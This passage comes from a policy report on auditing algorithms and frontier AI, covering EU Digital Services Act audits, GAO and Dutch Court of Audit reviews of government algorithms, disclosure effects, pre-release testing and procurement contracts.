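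Under that law, a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment is liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The consultant had no power over MORSECORP, but its finding made it much harder for the company to say it had not known.

| Route | Who acts on the finding | What the auditee can lose | Difficulty for AI |
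|---|---|---|---|
| GAO recommendation | The agency, or Congress if the agency refuses | Part of its budget | Legislators do not fund the developers |
| Tax assessment | The tax authority, subject to the courts | The tax owed, interest and a penalty | No formula turns an unsafe model into a sum of money |
| Audit opinion | Investors, lenders and the SEC | Loans, investment or its stock-market listing | Investors may gain from a risky launch while others bear the harm |
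| Certificate or contract | Customers, and prosecutors if the company lied | Sales, or three times the government's loss | Customers may have few other suppliers of equal quality |

Contracts are probably the easiest of these to adapt. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with stricter terms for defence and health. A developer that hid a bad result from a government customer might then face the same kind of lawsuit as MORSECORP. This threat would be weaker for a company with few government sales.

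### When publishing a finding helps

Publication can change behaviour even without a formal penalty. From 1998, larger water utilities in Massachusetts had to mail customers a yearly report on water quality and any violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) estimated that this cut the utilities' total violations by 30% to 44%. Johnson (2020) found that when the US workplace safety regulator issued press releases naming employers that had received large fines, other workplaces nearby also improved. The regulator would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

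AI audits provide similar evidence. The Gender Shades study named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ as makers of face analysis products that did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products some months later and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The comparison covers only five companies, and the three named ones knew which measure researchers would check next. Even so, the size and speed of the change suggest that naming the companies contributed to it.

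The best-known success of publishing inspection results is now doubtful. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, and for years scholars cited this as proof that simple disclosure works. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so admissions there would have fallen anyway. The same apparent effect showed up in southern counties that had not changed their grading.

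Restaurant notices can also do harm. Raji and colleagues cite research that found the notices did not reflect how safe the food was. Inspectors also spent a disproportionate amount of time settling whether the notices were accurate, which left less time to deal with hazards.

A water report lists measured contaminants and a press release describes a particular violation, but a restaurant's grade reduces one inspector's visit to a letter. If another inspector on another day would have given a different letter, customers learn little from the grade, and owners have good reason to dispute every point. A single safety grade for an AI model would have the same weakness, since small changes in a test can alter the result. Publishing the specific fault and the version tested would be more useful.

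### A year to fix things in private

Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the PCAOB gives an audit firm twelve months to fix its quality controls before publishing any criticism of them. Deloitte was the first of the four largest firms to miss the deadline. The board inspected it in 2007 and published the criticisms in October 2011.

The delay gives a firm less reason to dispute every sentence of the draft. But it also leaves companies and investors relying on the firm without knowing what the inspectors found, as they did with Deloitte for about four years.

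In computer security, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline is short because criminals may find the same flaw.

Delaying publication of an AI audit makes most sense when publishing would itself be dangerous. An evaluator who finds wording that defeats a model's safeguards should let the developer block it before publishing. There is less reason to delay a finding that managers ignored a warning, since nobody can use that to attack the model. A twelve-month wait would be too long in either case, because the developer might have replaced the model by then.

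### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already forces large technology companies to undergo audits that cover algorithms. Its Digital Services Act applies special duties to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks that their services create for society, including risks from the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Article 37 of the act sets out the audit, and related articles govern publication and enforcement:

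1. The platform hires and pays an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold it other services connected with the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and cannot stay for more than ten years in a row.
2. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer questions.
3. The auditor gives an opinion on each obligation, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion on some point, the report has to explain why.
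4. For anything short of positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable.
5. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the platform writes an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but must justify this and describe what it will do instead.
6. The platform sends both reports to the European Commission and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public versions.
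7. The Commission can question the platform and its auditor, inspect premises, and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of the law's effects on online advertising, describes the fifth step as a duty to take the measures necessary to implement the recommendations. This duty is stronger than the GAO's procedure because the platform must answer to a body that can fine it. But the Commission does not have to act on a negative opinion.

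### What the first two rounds found

The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Of 19 services, all but Wikipedia received a negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, a year later, 23 services were due for audit and 21 published their reports on time. Nineteen of those received negative opinions. The live-video site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat a positive opinion with comments.

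The 19 adverse opinions out of 21 under the Digital Services Act are much less alarming than they would be in company accounts, because the overall opinion does not distinguish between a platform that broke one minor rule and one that broke twenty important ones. To tell them apart, a reader has to go through the separate conclusions. In the second round, the rules on content moderation drew the most negative conclusions, according to the *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* by KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the act.

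The separate conclusions are hard to compare, too. Platforms must let users declare that a post is advertising and show that declaration to others. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, compares the reports on eight platforms and finds that auditors documented compliance with this duty in very different ways. Some of the variation arises because platforms may supply their own benchmark where the law uses a broad term. If the law requires a "timely" response to complaints, and one platform defines this as one day and another as ten, both could pass. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the publication of these benchmarks among the more useful features of the first reports.

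In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the audit reports on nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices, such as the statistics platforms publish on content they remove. The audits varied widely in technical depth, and auditors had few advanced methods for assessing complex algorithms.

Readers can't tell from the reports alone whether two platforms behaved differently or one auditor checked more thoroughly. To find out, the Commission could adapt the repeat measurements used in Gujarat by having a second team retest a few randomly chosen obligations at each platform and compare the results with the auditor's.

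### Whether enforcement followed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest test so far. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other auditors, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes X as switching auditors instead of carrying out FTI's recommendations, and questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. X may have had other reasons for the change, but nothing in Article 37 stopped it from dropping a strict auditor, and other audit firms are probably aware of that.

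In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million, on X for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks, the poor quality of its advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The audits cannot have started that case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. FTI's work may have strengthened the Commission's confidence, but the fine does not show that a negative opinion leads to a penalty.

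Politics may also slow enforcement. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes growing tension between European regulators and American platforms around the time of the fine.

Still, the act makes every large platform publish an outside auditor's criticisms each year, along with its own response to each recommendation. Voluntary AI assessments have not achieved this. Journalists and researchers can track a broken promise from one year's report to the next. The audits would have more effect if the Commission had to reply publicly to serious negative findings and platforms had to explain why they changed auditors.

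### Why so few AI audits have consequences

Outside such laws, consequences are even rarer. *AI Auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) surveyed audits by academics, regulators, journalists, law firms, civil society groups and consultancies, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. It argues that an audit's effect depends on its design and institutional setting as well as its technical method, so a more accurate test is not enough on its own to prompt action.

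Successful audits have led to voluntary moratoriums, lawsuits, congressional hearings, and companies withdrawing or redesigning algorithms, according to the earlier comparison of audit schemes by Raji and her co-authors. People remember these cases because the audits had an effect, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens.

An academic who finds bias in a product may publish a paper that no customer or regulator reads, and a consultant may write a report that the client can keep private. It would help auditors to identify, before they start, who could act on a bad result and what evidence that person would need. For a hiring tool, this might be an employment regulator who needs proof of a legal violation rather than a general fairness score.

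### What the law requires of frontier developers

The main laws on frontier AI in force in December 2026 do not require developers to hire an outside auditor. The White House accord promises external assessment, but it is voluntary.

| Rule | What it requires | Outside assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail | Optional, unless the Commission decides to evaluate a model itself or through experts | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
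| EU code of practice | Signatories follow detailed steps for assessing and reducing severe risks | Required for model evaluations, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Optional, but they must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety and reporting duties, largely on the Californian model | No general duty to hire an auditor | Takes effect in January 2027 |

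The code of practice comes closest to imposing a duty. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models for severe risks. The company can skip this testing if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none.

Even when they involve outsiders, these rules focus more on evaluating models than on auditing companies. California's disclosure rule lets readers see whether a developer used an outside evaluator, but it doesn't require one. Its fines are at most $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for the largest developers.

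The Digital Services Act goes further on audits, but it covers a developer only if the Commission has designated one of its services as a very large platform or search engine. The audit would then examine whether that service meets its duties under the act. It would not be a general review of how the company trains and secures its models.

### When the damage cannot be undone

Company auditors finish most of their work after the financial year has ended. Late findings still have considerable value, because a company can correct false accounts and compensate investors, and a taxpayer can pay overdue tax with interest. These remedies are imperfect, and Enron's shareholders, for example, recovered only part of their losses.

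Some AI developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. If an auditor later discovers that the model gives real help with biological weapons, the developer can take down the file but cannot retrieve the copies, and anyone who has one can train away its safeguards. The AI Act lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work reasonably well for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, but it would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

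A yearly audit is badly suited to this problem. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) covers the audit period from June 2024 to May 2025, and the platforms published that round's reports in late November and early December 2025. The public could therefore wait about eighteen months for an auditor's opinion of something Google did at the start of the period, and a frontier model's whole commercial life could be shorter than that.

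An audit of a dangerous capability has to come before any step that cannot be reversed. Drug regulation is a better precedent here than financial auditing, because the FDA reviews the evidence before a drug goes on sale. None of the frontier AI laws discussed above requires approval before release. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for the strictest duties, but does not need permission to release it.

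Developers could reduce the danger by taking the reversible steps first. A company that plans to publish a model's weights could offer the model through its own servers for several months, while auditors test it and study how people use it. If they found a serious fault, the company could still withdraw the model. But someone might steal the weights, and a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it, so an auditor would also need to examine security and internal use before the first launch.

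Testing before release also has drawbacks. The auditor has less evidence than after a year of real use, the company loses sales each week it waits, and outsiders have to wait for a useful model. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took more than eleven weeks, and few developers would accept such a delay for every minor update. A sensible rule would make the length of the audit depend on what the developer could undo after release. A small change to a hosted chatbot might need only automatic tests and a later review, while publishing a highly capable model's weights would justify a full audit and the power to stop the release.

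## Government audits of algorithms in practice

National audit offices can examine the algorithms that government agencies use without a new law on AI, because their existing powers cover an agency's software as well as its spending. The American and Dutch offices have each written a framework for such audits and applied it. Their audits have been good at establishing who is responsible for an algorithm but weak at assessing how it treats people.

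### The four parts of a finding

The GAO publishes the Yellow Book, the standards for auditing American public money. A full finding in a performance audit has four elements: criteria (what should happen), condition (what the auditor found), cause (why the two differ) and effect (the actual or potential harm). The recommendation should address the cause. If an agency skipped a test because nobody was responsible for it, telling the agency to run the test once will not stop it from skipping the test again next year.

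A finding in *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) fits this form well, although the national audit office that published the report, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), does not work under the Yellow Book. The finding concerns the National Office for Identity Data, which uses software to judge whether photos are good enough for passports and identity cards.

- Criteria: an agency remains responsible for an algorithm that a supplier builds and runs, so it must be able to check that the algorithm works as intended.
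- Condition: the office could not make that check and did not know which variables the software used.
- Cause: its contract with the supplier contained no clear agreements about the algorithm.
- Effect: the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often than others, and the office would not know.

The court recommended that agencies put such agreements in writing and continuously monitor whether suppliers keep them. In this finding, the court identified only a possible effect, which the Yellow Book allows. But a minister can more easily postpone action on software that might discriminate than on software shown to reject one group three times as often as another.

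### The GAO's framework

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* (2021) sets out criteria and procedures for auditing AI systems. GAO based it on a two-day forum with 23 experts, a literature review and interviews. The framework has four principles, each with several practices. The table restates one practice from each principle as a question and a check.

| Principle | Question for the agency | How an auditor could check |
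|---|---|---|
| Governance: clear responsibility for the system | Who must correct the system when it goes wrong? | Read the organisation charts and policies, then ask managers whether they understand their roles |
| Data: reliable and representative sources | Do the training data represent the people the system serves? | Analyse samples of the data and compare the results with the agency's own assessment |
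| Performance: results that fit the programme's aims | Does the system work on data it has not met before? | Repeat the agency's documented tests and try new data |
| Monitoring: reliability over time | What did staff do when they found a problem? | Trace problems in the monitoring records to documented corrections |

In most of the procedures for governance and data, the auditor collects and reviews documents and interviews people. The statistical analysis of training data is one of the few procedures that would produce new evidence. For performance, the GAO wants agencies to document their tests well enough for an auditor to reproduce the results. That helps when an agency has tested its system properly, but otherwise the auditor must design a test or report that none exists.

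### A privacy filter at Homeland Security

The GAO applied the framework to the Department of Homeland Security in *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024). The department's public inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. Staff reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory but did not confirm that they described AI.

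The other entry was a real AI tool. Companies and agencies send the department reports of cyber threats to share with others, and the tool flags personal information in them for an analyst to review. The GAO compared the department's work on this tool with 11 practices from the framework. The department had fully carried out four and partly carried out five. It had not documented where the data for developing the tool came from or assessed whether they were reliable. The GAO made eight recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them.

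These findings are useful because a filter built on unsuitable data could miss names it should catch. But the GAO judged the department's practices and did not measure how often the tool missed a name.

Much of GAO's other work on AI examines how many systems agencies have and how they manage them. GAO (2023) made 35 recommendations after 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. In July 2025 GAO reported that 11 agencies had nearly doubled their listed uses in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that their use of generative AI had grown ninefold. In May 2026 GAO found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its uses of AI, as required. The audit of the IRS's incomplete inventory is another example, though even a complete inventory would not show whether the systems in it work.

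### Nine Dutch algorithms

Dutch auditors had to respond to a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Until July 2020, the authority's benefits department had used a risk model that included nationality, which the data protection regulator judged discriminatory.

The Netherlands Court of Audit published its audit framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applied it to nine algorithms a year later. According to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the court looked for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and techniques, and included only algorithms in current use, which ruled out the abandoned benefits model.

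The auditors examined governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls such as limits on who can change the software. They considered ethical questions in all four areas. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important point.

| Algorithm | Technique | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching traffic fines to addresses | Data exchange | Passed | No high risks |
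| Flagging welfare payments for councils to check | Data exchange | Passed | No high risks |
| Assessing medical fitness to drive | Decision tree | Passed | No high risks |
| Awarding rent allowance | Decision tree | Failed | IT controls |
| Assessing state pension claims | Decision tree | Failed | IT controls |
| Screening claims for Covid business support | Risk model | Failed | IT controls |
| Finding earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search | Failed | Missing agreements with the supplier, IT controls |
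| Checking passport photos | Image recognition | Failed | Unclear contract, no bias check or privacy assessment |
| Forecasting where and when crime will occur | Machine learning | Failed | No bias check or privacy assessment |

The court deliberately picked risky algorithms, so six failures out of nine do not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. The three that passed were all technically simple, and the two complex ones both failed. None of the nine was both technically complex and able to make decisions automatically, so the audit did not cover the combination that worries people most about AI.

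The most common fault, found at six organisations, was not knowing whether only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone with improper access to a pension algorithm could alter many people's payments. The fault had little to do with AI, and the court had reported similar IT weaknesses across the government for years. Auditors who knew how to check access to a payroll system could apply the same skill here.

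To find other faults, auditors needed to know more about how the algorithms worked. Organisations often assumed that a system was working if it produced no error messages, and did not always compare the records that went in with those that came out, so an application could disappear without anyone noticing. In the Covid scheme, the algorithm automatically approved low-risk claims, which were paid within five days, and officials decided the rest. Nobody had analysed the differences between what businesses claimed and what they received, so the agency could not show that it was approving and refusing the right claims.

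The police forecasts relied on historical crime data. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, they would have recorded more crime there, and the system could send them back to the same streets. The police had not checked for this. They had also collected data on nationality that the calculations did not use.

The responsible state secretary promised to deal with the shortcomings. In the meantime she relied on a first-party check, asking ministries to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms that had failed the outside audit could stay in use. Their answers satisfied her. Some of the organisations disputed the audit's conclusions, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the replies from the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

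### Dutch audits since 2022

The court has since included algorithms in its annual audits of ministries. It examines three a year, according to the interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who both work at the court, describes the method. Auditors rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control leaves a high risk unless the context or another safeguard reduces it. They then decide whether the algorithm meets the requirements and whether to report a formal shortcoming to the minister.

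Three audits a year cover little of what the government uses. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that a survey by the court found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. About half had no proper risk assessment, and only 5% appeared in the public register. Auditing the 120 or so in regular use would take 40 years at the present rate. The court could use the agencies' own risk ratings to choose which systems to audit, but it warned that agencies have a reason to rate their systems too low, because high-risk systems must meet stricter rules under the EU's AI Act.

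In 2026 the court audited the police again, this time examining iTrechter, a system in which officers use profiles to search data from sources such as number-plate cameras. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026) reports that the police had never carried out a privacy impact assessment of the system. For about half the profiles examined, they had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data. They also could not always show that normal security measures were in place, because the software was partly outdated.

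The police justified the characteristics in each profile with objective information, and a public prosecutor reviewed the justification. This reduced the risk of direct discrimination, such as stopping people because of their nationality. But the police had done nothing about indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking characteristic affects one group more than others. For example, a profile based on a type of van could mostly pick out people from one immigrant community that uses such vans for work.

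Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen believe that the audits have made Dutch agencies more responsible, particularly about privacy. They saw the changes firsthand, but they are also assessing the effect of their own office's work. The police are a clear counterexample, because the court found no privacy assessment and no check for biased results in one police system in 2022, and found much the same in a different system in 2026.

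### A shared guide for machine learning

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a more technical guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It is for auditors who know some statistics but are not experts in machine learning. Its catalogue of risks and tests comes with a spreadsheet that auditors can use to work through them.

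The tests of data include checking whether the training data resemble the population and whether the developers kept separate data for testing. A model tested on cases it was trained on may do well because it has partly memorised them, and then do much worse on new people, a fault called overfitting.

To test a model's performance, an auditor can rerun it, compare the results with the figures the agency reported, and check whether it does as well in daily use. The auditor can also compare the model with a simple rule. If a complicated model finds 62% of incorrect claims and a three-question checklist finds 60%, the agency may have little reason to use a model that its staff cannot explain.

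Fairness tests compare results between groups. Suppose a model selects benefit claimants for fraud investigation, and an auditor has 1,000 honest claimants from each of two groups. If the model flags 50 from the first and 120 from the second, honest people in the second group are more than twice as likely to face an investigation. It is hard to find out who was honest, since agencies usually investigate only the people the model flags. Random checks would solve this, as they do for the IRS. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority, also recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of profiling.

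Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, drew on the guide and on the Dutch framework for its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. British auditors have had less to apply the guide to. In *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the National Audit Office (NAO) said it had come across few machine learning models that agencies used to make decisions.

### Why auditors seldom run the tests

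The Dutch court could often have tested the algorithms it examined. It saw the models and could outline how they worked, but it based its ratings on documents and interviews. It reported that it could not rule out bias in some algorithms because the agencies had not looked for any.

The Dutch auditors found that most of the agencies did not check for bias, and recommended that they start. An accountant who found controls this weak would do more testing.

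This approach is defensible because an agency must be able to monitor its own algorithm every month, and an auditor's single test would soon be out of date. A team that examines governance, privacy and IT security at three organisations a year also has little time for experiments. But an agency that disputes the risk, as the Dutch police did, is harder to persuade without a measured result.

Even a small test of the passport software could be useful. The court treated the software as a black box because the office could not see its variables, but an auditor would only need to submit photos to compare results. Suppose experts selected 1,000 acceptable photos from each of two ethnic groups, and the software rejected 20 from the first and 60 from the second. The rejection rates would be 2% and 6%, a gap of four percentage points with a margin of error of less than two points. The auditor would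 still need the supplier's help to find the cause of the gap.

Many agencies do not record ethnicity, which can make it hard to check whether an algorithm treats ethnic groups differently. One participant in the GAO's forum suggested estimating ethnicity from surnames and addresses, much as Elzayn and colleagues did for American tax audits. Such estimates are too unreliable for decisions about individuals, but they can reveal a large difference between groups.

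Journalists have shown that outsiders can test a government model. Rotterdam's municipal audit office warned in 2021 that the city's model for detecting welfare fraud could produce biased results. The news organisations Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and its training data and ran the model themselves. They reported in 2023 that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. The city had stopped using the model by then.

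Specialist inspectors also sometimes examine the algorithms themselves, not just the paperwork. In February 2026, inspectors at the Dutch justice ministry criticised the probation service for using algorithms full of errors to estimate the risk of reoffending, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). These inspectors know one field well, whereas a national audit office has to cover everything from pensions to policing.

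### The shortage of technical staff

In 2023 GAO told the Senate that the federal government faced a severe shortage of digital expertise. An official at one agency had described more than 2,000 vacancies requiring such skills. Government pay was uncompetitive, and many candidates would not wait for the slow hiring process. Audit offices recruit from the same market, where people who can test machine learning models can usually earn more building them.

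Agencies can also lack expertise and staff, which makes the auditors' work harder. Dutch organisations did not routinely have the expertise to study bias, and one had a small team trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments. An auditor who asks such an organisation for test results may receive nothing. The Dutch data protection authority found that only a few local audit offices studied AI, and only sporadically.

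Auditing algorithms requires expertise beyond data science. The Dutch auditors work in teams that combine law, privacy, IT and statistics, and their project lead says that "not one of the domains has the whole picture". For example, it may take a statistician to find that a model rejects more applicants from one group and a lawyer to judge whether the law permits the reason.

GAO's *AI Strategy* (August 2026) makes an AI-ready workforce one of its five priorities. Smaller audit offices could share a technical team, since few have enough models to audit to keep one busy all year. The five offices that produced the machine learning guide already share methods, and could start by testing similar systems together, such as the models that several countries use to select benefit claims.

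### Systems that agencies buy

The GAO advised agencies in 2021 to write contracts that give auditors appropriate access to a vendor's data, models and parameters. Without such a clause, the auditor may have no right to see them. Experts at the GAO's forum had already said that agencies lacked important information about their own systems partly because they bought them from commercial vendors.

Five years later, agencies still struggled with AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 of them at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Some officials had trouble getting technical experts to evaluate vendors' proposals, and found the costs hard to understand. The agencies also did not regularly collect and share what they had learned. According to Biometric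 Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, this made it harder for them to reuse good contract terms and improve their testing. GAO recommended that they collect these lessons and apply them to later purchases.

A good contract would let auditors submit test cases, see the vendor's own test results and examine earlier versions of the system. A large agency can insist on these terms when it orders custom software. It has less bargaining power with a frontier developer that sells a general-purpose model to millions of other customers, and the developer may refuse to show its training data to anyone.

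An agency's auditor can test a developer's model in the job the agency gives it, without access to the model's weights. If a benefits office uses a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, the auditor could give the chatbot 500 past questions with known correct answers and count the mistakes. This test would show whether the chatbot gives reliable advice on benefits, but not how the developer trained the model or whether it is dangerous in other uses. The contract should require the developer to announce each change before it takes effect, so that the auditor can repeat the test.
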